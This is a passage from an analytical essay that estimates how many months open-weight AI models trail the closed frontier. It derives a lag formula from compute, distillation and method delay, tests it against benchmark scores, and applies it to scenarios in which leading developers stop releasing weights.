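These figures are based on Anthropic's pace, so they would apply to the whole closed frontier only if Anthropic stayed in front or its rivals sped up as much. They also depend on the assumption that the two developers advanced equally fast before the change.

So far, open developers seem to have kept up. In Epoch's scores, the best open model gained about 12 points a year from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, and the best closed model gained about 13 a year from o1 to Fable 5. Even after more than a year of the faster progress that METR describes, the lag in early December 2026 was only three months. If AI research inside closed laboratories were already giving them a large advantage that open developers lack, the lag should have started to grow.

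From gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 to Thinking Machines' Inkling in July 2026, American open models gained only about 8 points in just over 11 months, about 60% of the pace of closed models. Ergo then closed much of the gap in a single release. With so few models, the measured pace depends heavily on where the period ends.

An allowance of zero to three months of extra lag a year from AI-assisted research seems reasonable for a well-funded successor. Six months a year would require the successor to gain nothing from public models, which is unlikely for Amazon or Meta but possible for a group with little money for computing. The allowance could become too low if closed developers kept their best models private for longer, because the gap between their tools and the successor's would grow.

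### If closed developers slow down

Closed developers could also slow down on purpose. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits for pretraining loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If every closed developer waited six weeks and the successors did not pause, the lag would eventually be up to six weeks shorter.

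A limit on loss alone would still let companies improve their models through reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the results for open models also hold for closed ones. Successors that kept their old pace would then eventually gain on the frontier. A successor six months behind would spend the first six months of the slowdown reaching levels that closed models had passed before it began, and its lag would start to shrink only after that. The successor might also slow down, because it would have fewer new closed models to learn from.

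Kaplan prefers to combine loss with other measures, including how much AI speeds up a company's own research. Anthropic has also proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new internal model for AI research. The wait would directly reduce the closed developers' private advantage and give successors time to catch up on the tools those developers were already using.

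## Calculating the lag under different assumptions

A short formula can estimate the lag from compute, distillation, the diffusion delay and the speed of the closed frontier. If successors improve as fast as closed developers, the formula gives a lag of about six months for a rich successor, about a year for one with a tenth of the closed developers' compute, and about two years for a small group with a hundredth. If successors improve more slowly, the lag keeps growing instead of settling. These figures are calculations, not published forecasts. Checks against real models show that the formula is more useful for showing how a change would move the lag than for predicting the lag itself.

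### The formula

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, which Cotra defines as training compute multiplied by efficiency. Let k be the yearly growth of the closed developers' training compute, as a natural logarithm, and a the yearly growth of their efficiency. If compute triples each year, for example, k is ln 3, or about 1.1. (This k is a growth rate, unlike the k in Ho and colleagues' equation, which measured how much a model's score rises with compute.) Setting today's effective compute at 1, the closed frontier after t years is at:

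ln E = k·t + a·t

A successor differs in three ways. It trains with R times less compute. It gets each method d years late, so its efficiency is what the closed developers had at time t − d. And if it distils stronger models, it needs D times less compute for the same result, which is equivalent to having D times more. Its effective compute is therefore:

ln E = k·t − ln R + ln D + a·(t − d)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gap of ln(R/D) + a·d. The closed frontier covers k + a in a year, so the time since it was at the successor's level is:

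lag = (ln(R/D) + a·d) / (k + a)

The result is in years and does not contain t, so the lag stays constant as long as the inputs do.

The lag depends on the logarithm of compute, so even a large disadvantage adds a limited number of months. Going from a tenth of the closed developers' compute to a hundredth adds no more to the lag than going from equal compute to a tenth. In February 2026 Lambert wrote that open models had stayed closer to the frontier than many experts expected, given how much more the leading American companies could spend, and wondered whether this logarithmic relationship was the reason.

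The formula treats R, D and d as fixed, which means the successor's compute grows as fast as the closed developers' and every method takes equally long to reach it. R is the ratio for one training run, and the formula has no separate term for experiments, so a shortage of research compute would have to appear as a longer delay or slower growth. The formula also assumes that a method helps every developer equally, though Davidson notes that some methods save more compute in larger runs. D and d overlap, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of that model's methods before working them out.

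The formula gives the lag on the day a successor releases a model. With six months between releases, the average lag would be about three months longer.

### Four worked cases

In the first, illustrative set of growth rates, training compute triples each year (k = ln 3) and efficiency grows sixfold (a = ln 6), so effective compute grows 18-fold.

If a successor has a tenth of the compute, a six-month delay and no distillation, it misses six months of efficiency growth, a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4. This puts it behind by a factor of 10 × 2.4, or about 24, in effective compute. At the closed frontier's growth rate of 18-fold a year, that is a lag of a little over 13 months.

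| Successor | R | D | d | Gap in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | 3 | 1 | 3 months | 4.7 times | 6.4 months |
| A tenth of the compute | 10 | 1 | 6 months | 24 times | 13.3 months |
| The same, with distillation | 10 | 4 | 6 months | 6.1 times | 7.5 months |
| Small group | 100 | 1 | 12 months | 600 times | 26.6 months |

The value of four for D is based on Anson Ho's guess, in an essay for Epoch AI, about how much compute distillation saves. Using this value shortens the lag in the second case by almost six months.

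Limited compute accounts for most of the small group's lag. Cutting the group's delay from 12 months to six would shorten the lag by about four months, while raising its compute tenfold would shorten it by almost ten months.

### With measured growth rates

The closed frontier gains 14 points a year on the ECI, which corresponds to roughly 33-fold annual growth in effective compute, compared with 18-fold in the illustration. Depending on the estimate, the 33-fold figure combines 3.9-fold growth in training compute with 8.5-fold growth in efficiency, or 1.6-fold growth in training compute with 21-fold growth in efficiency.

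*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of efficiency gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these multiply to a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

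| Case | Compute 3×, efficiency 6× | Compute 3.9×, efficiency 8.5× | Compute 1.6×, efficiency 21× | Compute 3×, efficiency 1.9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3, d = 3 months | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| R = 10, d = 6 months | 13.3 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| R = 10, D = 4, d = 6 months | 7.5 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| R = 100, d = 12 months | 26.6 | 23.1 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

The lags, in months, are so similar across the first three columns that the split between compute and efficiency hardly matters. The lags in the last column are longer because the closed frontier advances more slowly there and takes more time to cover the same distance.

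That column probably doesn't describe the present. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their runs used at most 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what Ergo probably took. Methods that work best at scale would show little benefit in runs that small. Combined with a tripling of compute, Patel and Han's efficiency figure implies that the frontier would advance by about seven ECI points a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate, six points a year, for models without reasoning, so the last column may be a fair guide to what would happen if the gains from reasoning ran out.

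Data supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and recipes supplied the rest. If data matters as much in large runs, successors would lose more if the leaders stopped publishing technical reports than if they withheld only their weights.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. That rate isn't a suitable growth rate for the formula, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and the drop may have been a one-off, as gw argues.

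A middle set of rates, with compute growing 2.5 times a year and efficiency 13 times, reduces the formula to a rule of thumb:

lag in months ≈ 3.4 × ln(R/D) + 0.74 × (delay in months)

Each doubling of the compute ratio adds about 2.4 months to the lag, and each extra month of delay adds about three weeks. With a six-month delay, the lag reaches one year when R/D is about 9 and two years when it is about 300. With a one-year delay, the lag reaches two years when R/D is about 80. A lag of several years would therefore require an extreme shortage of compute, very late access to methods, or slower growth.

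The 3.4 figure is uncertain because it depends on how many points a model gains from extra compute. Estimates of the lag caused by a tenfold compute disadvantage range from 6 to 9.5 months, depending on which generation of Llama they are based on.

### Comparison with real models

Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026 can be used to check the rule against existing models. The predictions below use a delay of 5.5 months, the middle of the current range, and a compute ratio of 10 for every model. That ratio is a rough estimate, which assumes that open training runs use about 10^25 operations and closed ones about 10^26. D is 4 for the Chinese developers and 1 for the American ones, which are forbidden by closed rivals' terms from training on those rivals' outputs.

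| Model | First closed model to reach its score | Measured release lag (months) | Rule of thumb (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | GPT-5 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| Ergo (Amazon), on Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Fable 5 | 5.8 | 12.0 |

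The rule predicts the lags of GLM-5.2 and Inkling to within about a month. It overestimates Kimi K3's lag by two and a half months, perhaps because Moonshot used more compute than assumed for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. A compute ratio of five instead of ten would lower the prediction to 4.8 months.

The rule's clear failure is Ergo, whose lag was half as long as predicted. Part of the difference comes from the index used for Ergo. Kimi K3's release lag was about three months on that index and 4.7 months on the ECI, so Ergo's would probably also be longer on the ECI. Amazon may also have gained a lot from studying Chinese weights, or have used its compute well. Ergo performed as though its net disadvantage in compute was less than twofold. The rule would have been too pessimistic about Amazon, the developer most likely to take over if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights.

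The result also depends heavily on D. If D were 1 for the Chinese developers too, the formula would give them a lag of 12 months, far longer than any measured lag. D covers anything that lets a developer do better than the formula's other inputs allow, including its own inventions, so this doesn't prove that the Chinese developers owe their position to distillation.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It scored 149.2 in April 2026, almost level with the 150 that GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates suggest it took about a seventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Allowing for the slightly lower score, DeepSeek's efficiency was about 5.6 times that of GPT-5. At 13-fold growth a year, closed developers' efficiency would have risen 6.3-fold in the same period. DeepSeek could have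 reached this efficiency by using methods seven months old and cutting its compute needs to a quarter through distillation, or equally by using methods as good as the closed developers' own and no distillation.

If DeepSeek depended on distillation, a successor that couldn't distil closed models would be several months further behind. If it relied on its own research instead, its successors would lose that research when DeepSeek stopped publishing.

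### If successors improve more slowly

The formula's lag is constant only if the successor and the closed frontier improve at the same pace. If the successor improves at a fraction f of the frontier's pace, its lag grows by 1 − f months each month. The table starts from a lag of six months.

| Successor's pace (f) | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
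| 0.8 | 8.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 0 (no progress) | 18 months | 30 months |

For a successor that starts a year behind, every figure would be six months higher. The last row also gives the maximum lag, because the lag cannot exceed its starting value plus the time since the stop.

A successor whose training compute stopped growing, but which still received every new method, would have an f of about 0.74 with the middle growth rates, and its lag would grow by about three months a year. If its compute grew 2.9-fold a year while the closed developers' grew 4.8-fold, the older trends for Chinese and other models respectively, f would be about 0.86 and the lag would grow by less than two months a year. An f of 0.5 is close to Ivanov's result for developers that can't pretrain better base models.

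Recent scores give a wide range of values for f. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fits a trend to each leading developer's ECI scores up to July. Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year, Z.ai 16.2 and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic gained 25, or 18.1 without an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Moonshot's f is therefore 0.97 compared with OpenAI, but 0.55 compared with Anthropic, or 0.76 without the Mythos Preview estimate. If Anthropic set the frontier and both trends continued, Moonshot's lag would grow by three to five months a year.

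On Artificial Analysis's main index, the same exercise gives the opposite result. scaling01 found the Chinese developers improving faster there and projected that they would overtake the American ones in late 2027. One suggested reason is that developers can train specifically for the skills the index tests. Another is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which approaches work. Whether f is above or below 1 depends on the index, which is a good reason not to project either trend far ahead.

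If a successor slows down, its lag starts to grow at once. If the closed developers speed up instead, the lag starts to grow only once the successor reaches the level they were at when they sped up.

The lag is therefore slow to show the kind of acceleration that Cotra describes, in which better AI speeds up AI research more and more. Suppose the closed frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, then doubles its pace today and doubles it again a year from now. A successor that starts six months behind and stays at 14 points a year would be 15 months behind after two years. The second doubling would not affect that figure, because the successor would still be below the level the frontier had reached when that doubling happened. The score gap, however, would have grown from seven points to 63, compared with 35 if the pace had doubled only once.

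### Results for the three kinds of stop

The table applies the rule of thumb to the ranges for compute and delay in each scenario. D is 4 for a narrow stop and 1 for the others. The last column starts from a measured lag and uses the rule only to add the effect of a longer delay.

| Scenario | R | Delay in months | Lag from the rule alone | Lag from a measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stop | 7 to 30 | 4 to 7 | 5 to 12 months | About 6 months |
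| Chinese stop, papers continue | 3 to 30 | 4 to 9 | 7 to 18 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese stop, papers end too | 3 to 30 | 6 to 12 | 8 to 21 months | 7 to 10 months |
| General stop | 10 to 100 | 12 | 17 to 25 months | None available |

In a narrow stop, Moonshot and Z.ai would keep their present compute and sources of methods, so the formula would give the same lag as today. That lag already reflects a compute ratio of 10 or more. It would grow only if something else changed. For example, if American restrictions halved the compute Moonshot could use for a training run, the rule would add 2.4 months.

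The last two columns differ most for a Chinese stop. The higher figures assume that American successors will have a tenfold disadvantage and nothing to offset it, as seems to have been true of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The lower figures start from Ergo's 5.8 months and are probably more accurate for the first year or two, because Ergo is the most recent of the three models and comes from the company with the most compute to spare. But they rest on one model and an index that tends to give short lags. If Ergo's lag were two months longer on the ECI, the final column would show nine to 12 months for a stop that also ended the publication of papers.

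The lag would also increase slowly, because old papers would stay useful for a year or more. It would probably still be near its present length when Amazon caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would happen around 25 February 2027 at the current lag. The full increase would appear only with later models.

For a general stop, the estimate has to rely on the rule alone, because no recent model from a small group has a score to start from. The closest case is Magistral Small, which was about nine months behind on Epoch AI's scores when Mistral released it in June 2025. That is encouraging, since it is far less than 17 months. But DeepSeek had published a working method for building reasoning models five months earlier, and Mistral would probably stop publishing in this scenario too.

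The ceiling matters most if every leading developer stops releasing weights. If they had all stopped on 3 December 2026, the lag would have grown from three months to 15 over the following year, whatever compute the successors had. A successor with a steady lag of 21 months would not match Kimi K3.1 Pro until June 2028. Different assumptions about compute and methods would therefore change the lag in the first 18 months only if they put a successor less than 21 months behind.

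A small group's lag might not level off, because its compute could easily stay the same for years. If it did, the group would fall another three months behind each year at an f of 0.74.

### Published estimates

Nearly all published estimates describe the present lag, while the leading developers still release weights. They can serve as the starting point for a calculation, but they aren't forecasts of the lag if those developers stopped.

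| Source | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Interconnects | Open models on the ECI since DeepSeek R1 | 3 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Moonshot and Z.ai, time to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |
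| Lambert | Open models, forecast of February 2026 | 6 to 9 |
| Amodei | Chinese models in dangerous cyber skills, May 2026 | 6 to 12 |

The choice of index explains some of the spread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but on the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind. scaling01 likewise put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, which scaling01 thinks measure everyday usefulness better than general ability.

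The ECI also has weaknesses. Interconnects, which uses it to put the gap at three to seven months since R1, points out that its programming tests give each model a simple set-up and a fixed number of tokens. In practice, people use models through tools such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with these tools. It isn't obvious whether better tools would help open or closed models more.

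Estimates also differ in whether they look back or ahead. Besides the usual lag, scaling01 estimates how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current frontier, which gives the longer figures in the table. The two measures would match if both sides progressed steadily at the same pace. The second is longer when the laggard is slower or, as here, when the leader has just made a large jump. Mythos Preview was also available only to selected organisations, so this comparison includes part of the lead that closed developers held in models they had not released to the public.

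On these trends, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. It may have done so in early November, about seven months after Mythos Preview, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model scored above Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which tends to overrate open models, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 one ECI point below Mythos Preview.

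In February 2026, Lambert forecast that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to keep trailing by six to nine months. This forecast assumes that the present developers keep publishing. By the rule of thumb, that lag corresponds to a net compute disadvantage of about two to four times, given today's delay. Kimi K3 and its successor have since trailed by less than the forecast range, while GLM-5.2 was within it.

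Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Later tests of open models on cyber skills support the lower half of that range. His estimate is longer than a general lag of four to six months but doesn't contradict it, because it covers only cyber skills, which open models have been slower to acquire than website programming. A lag of 12 months would correspond to a full tenfold disadvantage with no saving from distillation.

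Others expect the gap to widen but do not say by how much. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, whom it identifies as Z.ai's chief executive, saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. That was consistent with the scores when the essay appeared on 7 April 2026, as the strict ECI lag was nearing eight months. Two weeks later, Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to five months. Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China.

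A growing compute gap would take a long time to stretch the lag from months to years. If the compute ratio rises by two-thirds a year, as the older trends suggest, the lag grows by six months in about three and a half years. People who expect the lag to grow and people who expect it to stay near six months may therefore predict almost the same lag for 2027. A larger disagreement would have to come from AI research inside the closed companies, which could speed up their progress without speeding up their rivals' as much.

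The case for a lag of two years or more depends largely on money. If American and Chinese developers both stopped releasing weights, the leading open-weight developers would mostly be companies in other countries, which would struggle to raise enough money to train frontier models. They might invent better methods, but closed developers could copy those and apply them with more compute, so the advantage would not last.

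How much this matters depends on the size of the closed developers' training runs. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and one of 1.5×10^27, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next larger model, costs about $2.1 billion. A successor that stayed at 10^25 operations, with a six-month delay, would be about 12 months behind the 10^26 model and 22 months behind the larger one. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, so the cost of a single run has not yet kept such companies from competing. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, was roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was then six months old. But Mistral could learn from the Chinese developers' weights and papers. A company that also had to run those developers' experiments itself would need far more money than the final run costs.
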